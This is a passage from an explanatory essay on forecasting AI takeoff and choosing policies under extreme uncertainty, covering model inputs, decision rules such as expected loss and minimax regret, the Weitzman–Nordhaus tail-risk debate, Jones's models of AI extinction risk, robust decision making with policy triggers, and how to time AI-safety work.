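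The 2032 date is close to Lifland's December median for an automated coder. This is some evidence that the forecast doesn't depend on the larger model's complications, but it is weaker than agreement between two independent studies, because Kwa took his input ranges partly from other timeline models. He also saw no good way to test his model on data from before 2026, because AI was doing too little of the research then.

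### What a panel of experts expected

The fourth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in November and December 2025, asked about the observable effects of the same loop. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says the questions were meant to capture whether AI would cause an explosion in its own capabilities. The panelists forecast programming scores, company values, hiring and data centres, all of which such an explosion would change.

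The median expert expected the best score on a set of very hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, though that was five problems out of fifteen, so luck played a part. Experts also expected the leading AI companies to be worth $20 million per employee by 2030, up from $14.2 million. They gave a 5% chance that by the end of 2027 there would be three companies worth at least $10 billion with no more than five full-time employees each, and a 50% chance by the end of 2032.

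These forecasts fit steady progress much better than a takeoff in the next few years. The most useful one for a modeller is the median expert's forecast that the world's largest data centres would have 92 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, 2.6 times as much as in 2024, or growth of about 17% a year. In Kwa's model, computing power grows by a factor of 2.6 in a single year. Both can be right if chips get more efficient and AI takes up more of the capacity, but a modeller could have asked the panel about those too and used the answers as inputs.

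### How these models mislead, and what to do about it

Drawing each input independently makes extreme outcomes look too rare. In Kwa's model, 99% automation comes after 2036 only if ideas quickly get harder to find *and* better AI translates slowly into more automation. Suppose each has a 10% chance. If they are independent, both happen 1% of the time. But if research is harder than people think, both are likely to be true. If one raises the chance of the other to 50%, both happen 5% of the time. The modeller should therefore ask for some inputs conditionally: "If ideas quickly get harder to find, how quickly would you expect better AI to translate into more automation?"

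The AI Futures Model links some inputs. Runs with an early superhuman coder tend to have fast takeoffs. Among runs that reach this milestone in 2027, 35% have doublings that speed up more than in the *AI 2027* model, about twice the share among all runs. Kokotajlo isn't sure that an earlier milestone means a faster takeoff. He argues that if the milestone arrives late, companies will have accumulated a huge amount of computing power by then, and the takeoff could be extremely fast.

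Bounded distributions have no tails beyond their limits. A triangular distribution from 0.3 to 1 rules out a *β* of 1.1, and it makes values just inside the limits rare too. If the peak is in the middle, the top tenth of the range gets only 2% of the probability, and the middle 80% of the probability lies between about 0.46 and 0.84. Someone who gives 0.3 and 1 as the lowest and highest plausible values probably doesn't mean a distribution that narrow, and people's ranges are usually too narrow already. It's better to ask for the 10th and 90th percentiles and fit a curve that continues beyond them.

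The number of samples also matters for the tails. Kwa's graphs show 40 runs, which is plenty for seeing the typical path, but 40 runs will miss an outcome with a 1% chance about two times out of three. Ten thousand runs would fix that, but they wouldn't correct a poor choice of inputs.

A sensitivity test shows which inputs need the most careful estimates. The modeller varies one input at a time across its range and records how much the output changes. In Kwa's test, *β* and the speed of automation mattered most, while the much-debated labour share of research output had little effect. The test has to measure the output the planner cares about, because an input that barely changes the forecast date of an automated coder can still have the largest effect on takeoff speed.

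Testing a model's inputs can't reveal an error in its structure. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) built a model in which algorithmic progress depends on investment in computing power. They derived from it that time horizons must grow in proportion to computing power, so if growth in computing power slows, growth in time horizons slows too, and software alone can't cause a takeoff. Their experimental evidence was limited, and METR's guess that AI caused most of the recent acceleration is evidence against the model. But METR is very unsure of that guess, so the model should still get some weight.

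The remedy is a mixture of models, which is a linear pool with models in place of forecasters. If a planner gives 60% weight to a model with a 30% chance of a takeoff in under a year and 40% to one with a 1% chance, the combined probability is about 18%. AI Futures Project's August forecast was also a mixture, which weighted three methods based on coding uplift, revenue and time horizon. However, these methods only estimate when the automated coder arrives, and they share the rest of the model, so the mixture captures little of the structural uncertainty in takeoff speed.

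Authors can also steer a model towards what they already believe. AI Futures Project admits that its members may have done so unconsciously when they chose inputs, although they tried not to look at the results first. Lifland did see the results of the simple uplift calculation before setting his inputs for it. Kokotajlo was struck that all three August methods gave him nearly the same date, and he became slightly more confident. But he had guessed the inputs for all three, and someone who expects an automated coder in 2028 will tend to find inputs that lead to 2028 plausible. Different people should supply the inputs for each method, or forecasters should at least write their inputs down before anyone runs the model.

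The choice of data to extrapolate causes similar problems. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons projected from benchmarks with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons double every four months, a constant 33-fold gap would delay the forecast by only about 20 months. Naam's more serious finding is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real-world horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. AI Futures Project had already given uplift more weight than time horizon in August, partly because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs. That answers some of the criticism, but uplift figures come largely from employees' opinions of their own productivity.

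The *AI 2027* forecasters disagreed from the start, though the scenario doesn't show it. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the project's timelines forecast, had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did.

Finally, the forecast should include an explicit probability that the model is wrong in some way nobody has thought of. Brendan Halstead, who joined Lifland and Kokotajlo as a forecaster in August, adjusted for this by hand. The model gave him a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought these figures were too confident and lowered them to 60% and 80%. For takeoff, he set a minimum length of six months in a quarter of the runs, in case real research has delays that the equations leave out. He also capped each run at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped,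 to allow for AI speeding up chip production.

The share for "the model is wrong" should grow when the model is surprised. Suppose a forecaster had started with a 10% chance that the AI Futures Model was badly wrong, and thought that in that case a speedup of 1.7 by November 2026 had a 30% chance. The model itself gave it at most 4%. After METR's estimate, and taking that estimate at face value, the chance that the model is wrong becomes

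(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.04) = 45%.

Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs that match the new evidence, which updates the inputs but leaves out this 45%. They also looked for errors in the model's structure, without reaching firm conclusions, and checked its answer against simpler methods. The simpler methods gave later dates than the filtered model, but mostly still in 2027.

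## Choosing when the likely case and the extremes disagree

Suppose a government expects AI to change the economy slowly but sees some chance of growth above 10% a year, with millions of people losing their jobs faster than they can retrain. It can carry on as it is or prepare, for example by building a benefits system that can expand within weeks. Here are some invented costs, in billions of dollars.

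| | Ordinary case | Extreme case |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 200 |
| Prepare | 4 | 60 |

Preparing wastes 4 in the ordinary case and saves 140 in the extreme case. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how likely the extreme case is and on the government's decision rule.

### One decision under several rules

A government that plans only for the most likely outcome would carry on as before, even if the extreme case had a probability of 49%.

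To minimise *expected loss*, the government weights each cost by its probability. If the extreme case has probability *p*, carrying on has an expected loss of 200*p* and preparing has an expected loss of 4(1 − *p*) + 60*p*. The two are equal at

*p* = 4 / (4 + 140) = 1/36, or about 2.8%.

Preparing for the extreme case leads to smaller losses on average if the probability of that case is above a threshold. The threshold equals the loss from preparing needlessly, divided by the sum of that loss and the net amount that preparing would save in the extreme case.

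The *worst-case rule* (maximin for gains, minimax for losses) ignores probabilities and selects the action whose worst result is least bad. The worst results here are 200 and 60, so the government prepares.

Under *minimax regret*, the government picks the action whose largest regret is smallest. An action's regret is how much worse it does than the best action available in the same case. Carrying on has a regret of 0 in the ordinary case and 140 in the extreme case, while preparing has regrets of 4 and 0, so the government again prepares.

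| Rule | Carry on | Prepare | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely case only | 0 | 4 | Carry on |
| Expected loss, *p* = 1% | 2 | 4.6 | Carry on |
| Expected loss, *p* = 5% | 10 | 6.8 | Prepare |
| Worst case | 200 | 60 | Prepare |
| Minimax regret | 140 | 4 | Prepare |

Of these rules, only expected loss takes account of both how bad the extreme is and how likely it is. Planning for the most likely case leaves out the severity of the extreme. Someone who uses the worst-case or regret rule would prepare for the extreme even at odds of one in a billion, because those rules don't use probabilities.

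The *Hurwicz rule* averages each action's best and worst results, using a weight for pessimism. In this example, the government prepares if it gives the worst result a weight of more than 2.8%. The arithmetic is the same as for expected loss, but the weight doesn't have to be based on evidence.

### Finding the threshold before asking for the probability

The three earlier forecasts of growth above 10%, which were 1%, 5% and 40%, combine to 15.3% under the linear pool, 6.6% under the geometric mean of odds and 5% under the median. All three results are above the 2.8% threshold for preparing, so a government that minimises expected loss prepares whichever rule the analyst uses. If the loss from preparing needlessly were 15.6 instead of 4, the threshold would be 10%. The analyst's choice of rule would then in effect decide the policy, because the government would prepare if she used the linear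 pool and carry on if she used either of the other two.

It therefore makes sense to work out the threshold first and then ask experts about probabilities close to it. The threshold here, one in 36, is the chance of rolling a double six. An interviewer can ask the economist whether she would rather win an imaginary prize if growth passes 10% or if two dice both come up six. Her answer shows whether her probability is above or below the threshold, and she doesn't have to state a small percentage. If she is sure that the probability is between 5% and 20%, this decision needs no further precision.

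Choosing the wrong action does little harm when the true probability is close to the 2.8% threshold. The expected loss is 144 times the difference between the two. A government that prepares when the true probability is 2% loses about 1.1 on average, while one that carries on when it is 15% loses 17.6. The interviewer should therefore spend most of her time on experts whose plausible answers extend far to both sides of the threshold.

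The decision can also set the boundary of the "extreme case". Helgeson describes a study of Boston's water supply in which Brown and colleagues started with the goal that the reservoirs should have a 95% chance of meeting demand in any year. They worked backwards to find the combinations of rainfall and temperature at which the existing reservoirs would miss that goal. Climate scientists then only had to estimate the probability of those combinations, which is much easier than forecasting the whole climate. A finance ministry could likewise find the pace of job losses at which its benefits system breaks down, and ask economists how likely losses are to reach that pace, instead of asking about a round number like 10% growth.

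Helgeson points out a drawback of this method: it groups very different outcomes together. Here, growth of 11% and growth of 60% both count as the extreme case, with a single cost of 200. That cost has to be an average, and if the tail is heavy enough, the average may not exist.

### When the extreme case has no worst outcome

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed how the expected loss from a catastrophe can become infinite. His argument starts from risk aversion, *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls by half if *γ* is 1 and by three-quarters if *γ* is 2. As consumption falls toward zero, the value of a dollar rises without limit.

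Weitzman then considered what happens when nobody knows how uncertain the future is. If growth follows a normal curve with a known standard deviation, terrible outcomes are so rare that the expected harm is finite. In practice, people have to estimate the standard deviation from limited data, and allowing for errors in that estimate turns the normal curve into Student's *t* curve, which looks almost the same in the middle but has power-law tails. As outcomes get worse, the harm then grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the expected harm is infinite. No finite amount of data fixes this unless there are already strong grounds for ruling out a very large standard deviation. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

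Capping the harm removes the infinity, but the answer then depends on the cap, and nobody has a good way to choose one. Weitzman considers a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life, with a *γ* of 2. If society values its survival at 1,000 times yearly consumption per person, it should be willing to give up 83% of its consumption to remove the risk. At 100 times, which is roughly how people value an individual life, the same formula gives 33%.

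Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. His later paper, Nordhaus (2010), *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, has a simpler model that makes the conditions easy to see. Suppose the chance that consumption falls below a fraction *c* of today's level is proportional to *c*^*a*. Each further tenfold fall is then 10^*a* times less likely and hurts 10^(*γ* − 1) times as much, so the expected loss is finite if

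*γ* − 1 < *a*.

With *a* = 3 and *γ* = 2, each further tenfold fall adds a hundredth as much to the expected loss as the one before. With *γ* = 5, it adds ten times as much, and the total is infinite. (Weitzman's tail is much heavier than this one because he applies the power law to the growth rate, which is the logarithm of consumption.)

Nordhaus estimated *a* from falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He found about 4.2 for falls of at least 15% and 2.4 for those of more than 70%. Using 3 as a round figure, he concluded that *γ* would have to be at least 4, which is more than economists normally observe. This result offers some reassurance about wars and revolutions, but it is weaker evidence about AI, which could affect every country at once and leave none able to send aid.

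His point about policy applies more widely, because a choice between two actions depends on how their outcomes differ. If no available policy could stop the worst asteroid, that asteroid shouldn't affect the choice of policy, however much it adds to the expected loss.

In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) noted that Nordhaus's own climate model uses the utility function Nordhaus had objected to. If the function gives absurd answers in extreme cases, that model's recommendations are fragile too. Weitzman had also averaged the upper tails of 22 studies of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. Nordhaus objected that if the studies rely on independent data, combining them should narrow the range. Weitzman answered that the studies were mostly rival models. Economists' growth forecasts are better suited to a linear pool for the same reason.

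Leaving out the tail is an assumption, as Weitzman argued, but an infinite expected loss also depends on an assumption, as Nordhaus replied. In AI forecasts, the analyst has often drawn the tail herself by fitting a curve through three percentiles, which don't determine the tail's shape. She can check whether the shape matters with a test that Nordhaus describes for building codes. The test works out the safe distance from a fault for the worst earthquake in a hundred years, then for the worst in a thousand, and so on. If the distance levels off, she can ignore the far tail. If it keeps growing, from 100 metres to 200, 400 and 1,000, there is no best policy.

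The table applies this test to the government's choice. Each entry is the probability of the extreme case above which the government should prepare. The entries assume that the loss in the extreme case is at least 100 and has a power-law tail, and that preparing always removes 70% of the loss, as it did in the original example.

| Exponent of the tail | Losses capped at 10,000 | Losses capped at 1 million |
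|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 0.03% |

With an exponent of 2, the average loss is 200, as in the original example, whatever the cap. With an exponent of 0.5, raising the cap a hundredfold lowers the threshold tenfold, so the decision depends on where the cap is set. An analyst whose case falls in the bottom row should ask the experts what could physically limit the loss, rather than report that the government must prepare at almost any probability. She should be just as suspicious of a thin-tailed curve that lets her ignore the problem.

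### Fanaticism

Philosophers call a decision rule *fanatical* if any probability, however tiny, can determine the choice when the stakes are high enough. Minimising expected loss is fanatical when losses have no upper limit. Nordhaus imagines an asteroid that the world could deflect for $10 trillion. Under the utility function he criticises, the world should pay even if the chance of impact is 1 in 10^1,000,000. In the government's example, raising the extreme loss from $200 billion to $200 trillion lowers the threshold probability to about 1 in 35,000. A lobbyist could therefore sway the decision by claiming a larger loss, without showing that the disaster is more likely.

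One response is to cap losses, which brings back the problem of choosing the cap. Another is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off. Weitzman considers it arbitrary to round a probability down to zero just because it is small and imprecise. The result also depends on how finely someone divides the risk. If the extreme case could come about in ten independent ways, each with a 0.5% chance, a 1% cut-off removes all ten, even though the chance that at least one of them happens is about 5%.

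The fanaticism objection is serious when a probability is so small that nobody could tell it from one a thousand times smaller. But it isn't a good reason to ignore a 3% chance of explosive growth, since people insure their houses against fires that are less likely than that.

### Doing without a single probability

A planner may not want to average forecasts of 1%, 5% and 40%. Economists call uncertainty about the probabilities themselves *ambiguity*, and several decision rules for handling it use the whole set of forecasts.

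*Maxmin expected utility* judges each action by its expected loss under the probability in the set that is worst for that action. At 40%, the highest forecast, carrying on has an expected loss of 80 and preparing has one of 26.4, so the government prepares. This rule is milder than the plain worst-case rule. If the forecasts ran only from 0.1% to 2%, the government would carry on, because its expected loss would be 4, compared with 5.1 for preparing. But in this example the choice depends only on the highest forecast, which may be a typing error.

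In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) object that such rules give the extreme members of the set too much influence. Two policies might do equally well under the most extreme assumptions while one does much better under moderate ones, and the rule would rank them equally. More permissive rules can leave too many options open. One allows any action that is best under at least one probability in the set. Carrying on is best at 1% and preparing is best at 40%, so this rule allows both and doesn't help someone writing a budget choose between them.

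Researchers at RAND favour *robust satisficing*, which means choosing the action that does acceptably well across the widest range of futures or probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad examined it by argument rather than experiment, because the method is new and the decisions it is meant for take decades to play out.

They compare it to an election in which each probability distribution counts as a vote for every action that is acceptable under it. Suppose the government can accept an expected loss of up to 8. Carrying on is acceptable only at 1%, while preparing is acceptable at both 1% and 5%, so preparing wins by two votes to one. If the limit is 4, carrying on wins by one vote to none. The limit therefore needs its own justification, for example that it is the largest loss the government could borrow to cover.

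Letting each distribution count as a vote for several actions avoids vote-splitting. Suppose a mix of carbon taxes and subsidies does best under 60% of the distributions, and a tax alone does best under the other 40%. If each distribution counted only as a vote for its best action, offering two versions of the mix could split the 60% into two groups of 30%, and the tax alone would win with 40%.

RAND's researchers usually define "acceptable" in terms of regret, which raises a similar problem. It appears in the government's example if we add a third action, racing ahead, which gains 150 in the ordinary case and loses 10,000 in the extreme case.

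| | Regret, ordinary case | Regret, extreme case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 150 | 140 | 150 |
| Prepare | 154 | 0 | 154 |
| Race ahead | 0 | 9,940 | 9,940 |

The regret rule rejects racing ahead, which is a terrible gamble, but including that option switches the rule's choice from preparing to carrying on. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed limit for this reason, provided it doesn't change with the options. A fixed limit also fits the ordinary meaning of catastrophe, because an unavoidable disaster is still a disaster even though no action has any regret.

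Mogensen and Thorstad's hardest question for robust satisficing is whether it really avoids probabilities. To say that a policy works in *most* futures, a planner has to count them, and counting them equally looks a lot like calling them equally likely. If she gives each of the three forecasters one vote because each is equally likely to be right, she has committed herself to the linear pool's 15.3%. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest denying that any one distribution in the set is correct, but they admit that this doesn't work when the planner counts futures, since exactly one of those will happen.

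The set is still useful as a check on the expected-loss calculation. The forecaster who said 1% would rather carry on, but by her numbers the expected loss from preparing is only 2.6 higher. By the numbers of the forecaster who said 40%, the expected loss from carrying on is 53.6 higher. The government can therefore see that preparing is the safer compromise without deciding which forecaster is right.

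### Extremes on both sides

In the example so far, preparing reduces the harm from the only disaster. The list of cases could also include a rare one in which the preparations themselves go badly wrong, perhaps because the government uses its new emergency powers to stay in office. The loss in that case is 300 if the government prepared and nothing if it didn't. Adding this case makes carrying on the better choice under both the worst-case and regret rules, however unlikely the case is. Whoever draws up the list can therefore get either answer from these rules by including the case or leaving it out.

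A decision based on expected loss is less sensitive to the addition of an extreme case. If the original extreme case has a probability of 5%, the government should still prepare unless the new case has a probability above about 1.1%. But the government now has to ask experts about both tails. Weitzman raised the same difficulty for climate policy, since remedies such as nuclear power and engineering the climate also have dangerous tails. He also asked whether extreme precaution, taken literally, would freeze all progress.

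For AI, the largest cost of precaution may be the benefits people never get. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, weighs these against the risk of extinction. In his simpler model, AI raises growth to 10% a year, but each year of using it brings a 1% chance that everyone dies. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as

value of a year of life / yearly consumption < growth rate / yearly risk = 10.

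For the average American, the left side is about 6 today. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. How quickly it rises depends on *γ*. If *γ* is 1, society should use the AI for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times as high, and accept a total extinction risk of 33%. If *γ* is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the limit falls from 10 to 5 and society shouldn't use the AI at all. Jones made up both yearly risk figures for illustration, so the main finding is how much the answer changes with *γ* and the yearly risk.

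His richer model has a single risk of extinction at the moment society adopts the AI. The table shows the largest risk worth taking.

| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When *γ* is above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling. At 1.01 the ceiling is so high that infinite consumption justifies a 93% risk of extinction, but at 2 or 3 the ceiling is much lower and infinite consumption justifies only a small risk. At those values, longer lives justify a much larger risk, because they are the same kind of good that extinction would take away. When *γ* is exactly 1, there is no ceiling, and society should accept any risk short of certain death in exchange for infinite consumption. This is fanaticism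 about an extremely good outcome, and Jones finds it unappealing.

Giving the future more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. When Jones discounts the future much less, with *γ* at 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen lives and rises from 30% to 91% if it does.

These limits are probably too high as a guide to policy. Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, and he notes that many people disagree. The models also compare adopting AI now with never adopting it. If waiting five years would make AI much safer, society would give up only five years of benefits, and a far smaller risk could justify the delay.

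Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI is coming and asks how much society should pay to make it safer. In his baseline, the risk of extinction within ten years is 1%, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. With a *γ* of 2 and lives valued at $10 million each, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year, even if nobody cares about future generations.

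He then varied the inputs in 10 million simulations. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was too small or spending reduced it too little. Zero was the most common result, so here too the mode and the mean lead to different policies. A government has to choose its spending before it knows which run resembles the real world, and 8.1%, the average of the best levels in each run, needn't be the best single choice.

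With Jones's other baseline inputs, spending becomes worthwhile once the ten-year risk passes about 0.24%. The 2022 forecasting tournament's median estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 fall on either side of that threshold. Superforecasters gave 0.38% and AI experts gave 3%, which are about 0.05% and 0.4% per decade if the risk is spread evenly. A government should spend about 5% of GDP every year if it accepts the experts' estimate, and nothing if it accepts the superforecasters' estimate, even if it also values one future generation, which would lower the threshold to 0.08%.

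## Building policies that work across the whole range

The decision rules so far are for making a single choice between fixed actions. But a government can also prepare a little now, watch what happens, and do the rest later if necessary. Flood and drought planners have two methods for designing such policies. In Robust Decision Making, they test a policy against many possible futures to find where it fails. With adaptive pathways, they agree in advance on the signs that would make them switch to a different course of action.

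### Running a policy through many futures

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a method that starts with candidate policies, whereas planners usually start with a best estimate of the future and look for the policy that suits it. The analyst lists the policies, a test that a policy has to pass, and the factors nobody can predict, each with a wide range of values. A computer then draws thousands of combinations of these factors and runs every policy through all of them.

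Next, she looks for what the failures have in common. A search program can narrow the range of one unknown after another until most of the futures left are failures. It might find, for example, that the policy fails when job losses are fast and tax revenue falls. She revises the policy to deal with those futures and runs everything again. Probabilities are needed only at the end, when someone has to decide whether the remaining failures are likely enough to be worth paying to prevent.

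In a simplified example, a government plans income support for people who lose their work to AI, with payments starting when labour force participation falls below a set level. The government measures participation among people aged 25 to 54, because participation among all adults also falls as the population ages. In the United States, this age group has roughly 130 million people, and about 84% of them are working or looking for work. Each percentage point is therefore about 1.3 million people.

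Suppose the trigger is 81%. If the government builds the payment system only after the trigger fires, the first payment arrives two years later. If the system already exists, it arrives after six months, including the wait for statistics. The policy fails if more than 6 million people have left the labour force before the first payment. That number is

1.3 million × (fall before the trigger fires + yearly fall × lead time),

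with both falls in percentage points. The table gives the result for three speeds.

| Policy | Falls 0.5 points a year | Falls 2 points a year | Falls 6 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the system after the trigger fires | 5.2 million | 9.1 million | 19.5 million |
| Build the system now | 4.2 million | 5.2 million | 7.8 million |
| Build it now and add a second trigger: a one-point fall within six months | 4.2 million | 2.6 million | 5.2 million |

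The first policy works only if the change is slow. Building the system now makes the policy work in the middle future too, but it still fails in the fastest one, because nothing happens until participation has fallen three points. Adding the second trigger, which responds to speed, makes the policy work in all three futures.

A full analysis would vary many more factors and would probably reveal futures where the third policy fails too. AI might push down wages while people keep their jobs, so participation hardly moves and neither trigger fires. Or wage tax revenue might collapse just as the payments begin. The analyst would then add a trigger based on wages, or find another source of money, and test the policy again.

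*Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes the aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. Choosing the ranges still requires some prediction. Someone chose 6 points a year as the fastest fall worth testing, and a policy that passes at 6 could fail badly at 10. The limit of 6 million people also needs a justification, as any limit does under robust satisficing.

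### Choosing the trigger

An adaptive plan has four parts: an action to take now, signposts to watch, triggers, and the action that follows each trigger. In the example, the government builds the payment system now, watches participation, and starts paying when either trigger is met.

The best-known plan of this kind is the Thames Estuary 2100 Plan, which protects London from flooding. *Evidence to support an adaptive approach to flood and coastal risk management* calls it a world-leading example. British flood planners prepare for 2°C of warming but also plan for higher levels, including 4°C, and they tie further action to specific thresholds. The Thames plan leaves the decision on whether to replace the Thames Barrier until around 2040, so that a new barrier could be ready by about 2070.

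The trigger has to fire well before the damage starts. Auckland Council, which uses the method for sea-level rise, gives the example of floods becoming more frequent than an agreed number, at which point the council switches to another course of action before serious damage occurs. For a quantity that falls, like participation, the rule is

trigger = level at which damage starts + fastest plausible yearly fall × lead time.

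Suppose the existing benefits system would break down if participation fell to 78%, and participation might fall by 6 points a year. With a lead time of six months, the trigger should be at 81%. With a lead time of two years, it should be at 90%, and the government should start building now because participation is already below that, at 84%.

Shortening a policy's lead time is often easier than improving the forecast. Governments tend to be slow, while AI can improve quickly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that AI could hardly produce one sensible line of code four years earlier and now does most of the programming at the leading AI companies. A law that authorises payments in advance removes at least the months of debate that would otherwise delay them.

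Triggers can also fire falsely. The simplest check is to test them on past data. Participation among Americans aged 25 to 54 dropped below 81% in the mid-2010s, after the financial crisis, and again in the pandemic of 2020, so the 81% trigger would have fired twice for reasons unrelated to AI. The trigger based on speed would have fired only in 2020. The government could add a condition that output must still be growing, since output should keep growing if AI replaces workers but falls in a recession. That would have prevented the false alarm in 2020. But some economists in the growth survey thought that job losses from AI could reduce spending. If they are right and output stops growing, the condition would block the payments when people need them most.

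A policy trigger with a good record can also give a false alarm. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed that the US government send people money automatically when unemployment, averaged over three months, rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. Unemployment had risen this much early in every US recession since the 1970s. It did so again in the summer of 2024, but no recession followed. Sahm doubted the signal at the time because unemployment had risen partly from more people looking for work.

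The harm from a false alarm depends on how easily the government can undo its response. If a bad statistic triggers extra payments that stop when participation recovers, the government wastes some money. A permanent new tax would be much more expensive. The payments should stop at a slightly higher level of participation than the level that starts them, or they could switch on and off every few months.

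### What it is worth to keep an option open

The earlier example of a government that can prepare or carry on shows when a trigger is worth having. With a 5% chance of the extreme case, carrying on had an expected loss of $10 billion and preparing had one of $6.8 billion. Now add a third choice. For $1 billion, the government can keep the option to prepare later at short notice. Suppose the trigger fires in time in 80% of extreme cases and fires falsely in 10% of ordinary ones. The expected loss, in billions, is

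1 + 0.05 × (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 200) + 0.95 × 0.1 × 4 = 5.8.

Keeping the option open is the best of the three, but this depends heavily on the trigger firing in time in 80% of the extreme cases. If it did so in only half of them, the expected loss would be 7.9, and preparing at once would be better. The two options are equally good at about 65%.

Option value, the benefit of being able to decide later with better information, is high when the extreme case develops slowly enough to see coming. A takeoff that lasts a few months may leave no time to use the option, so a government that worries about fast takeoffs should do more beforehand. It should also be wary of anything it can't undo. If a company delays publishing a model's weights by a year, people lose a year of benefits, but nobody can recall published weights that turn out to be dangerous.

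The same reasoning applies to slowing AI down. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz discusses a letter from AI company employees calling for the ability to pace AI development. He argues that in many futures people will need that ability, that it requires cooperation between companies and then governments, and that they can't create it at the last minute. Someone can accept this without wanting a slowdown today. OpenAI responded to the letter by saying the world may need to pace AI at some point.

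### How far these methods have got with AI

Hardly anyone has used the full Robust Decision Making method on AI policy. Free software for generating and searching through possible futures has existed for years, but in 2026 people who wanted a model of this kind for AI were still writing proposals for one.

AI Futures Project's policy simulator is the closest thing to a tool for testing AI policies across the whole range of futures. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses it to estimate how long various measures would delay AI milestones, and gives the median of a wide range of results. That resembles the step in which the analyst runs a policy through many futures, but it doesn't test whether the delay is long enough to prevent harm or search for the conditions under which it isn't. All the futures also come from one set of equations.

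Good signposts are harder to find for AI than for floods. Anyone can measure the sea level, but much of the evidence about how fast AI research is speeding up is held by a few companies with commercial reasons to keep it secret. Outsiders may therefore learn of a change only when it is time to react. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that independent auditors check the figures. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power to make AI more capable and 4% for other research, including safety. A shift between those two would be a useful signpost even for a government with no plans to slow AI development.

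### How much effort to aim at an early arrival

People who fund or do work on the risks of AI face a related choice about how much effort to put into projects that would be useful only if transformative AI arrives soon, and how much into projects that would be useful only if it arrives late.

In the Forethought essay that reported Kokotajlo's distribution, Toby Ord argues for planning across the whole range of dates. His median is 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. He warns governments against choosing whichever credible date they like. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as usual because no eruption is also credible. He also warns against waiting for certainty, which will probably come too late for anything but crude responses.

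Ord thinks that governments, academics and civil society should do more to hedge against transformative AI arriving early, because the world would be least prepared for it then. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk have gone beyond hedging and are betting on an early arrival. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, different companies may lead the field, China may make its own advanced chips, and voters may feel very differently about AI. Plans that depend on today's leaders and institutions would then be of little use, while slow projects such as founding a research field could have produced benefits many times greater than the effort they took.

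Ord gives the example of writing a book that would take about five years to have an effect. He sees a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives before then, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. It is still the better choice if it would do at least 1.25 times as much good as the best quick project. For someone who puts the chance at 70%, it would have to do at least 3.3 times as much good. Ord adds that work on AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, which counts further against slow projects. He still guesses that if a person's best option before these adjustments takes five to ten years, it will remain the best about half the time.

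Dates are only part of the question, because effort may also have more leverage in some scenarios, meaning that it does more good if they come true. For work that prevents an AI takeover, leverage depends on how much the work reduces the risk and how good the future would be without a takeover. Two researchers separately guessed the second factor by multiplying the chances of avoiding an extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, giving power to people with good enough values, and making good use of those values. One got 0.21 if AI research is automated around 2027 and 0.27 if it is automated around 2035. The other got 0.044 and 0.068. Their estimates differ almost fivefold, but both are roughly 30% to 50% higher for 2035, mainly because a very early and fast takeoff makes it easier for a small group to seize power. Both researchers put 2045 below 2035, largely because authoritarian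 governments may have more influence by then.

The guesses are rough, and the researchers say so, but the method is useful. An effort is worth aiming at 2027 rather than 2035 if

P(2027) × reduction in 2027 > P(2035) × reduction in 2035 × 1.3 to 1.5,

where each reduction is the amount by which the effort lowers the risk of a takeover in that scenario. If the two dates are equally likely, the effort has to reduce the risk 1.3 to 1.5 times as much in 2027. If 2027 is twice as likely, it needs to achieve only 0.65 to 0.75 times as much.

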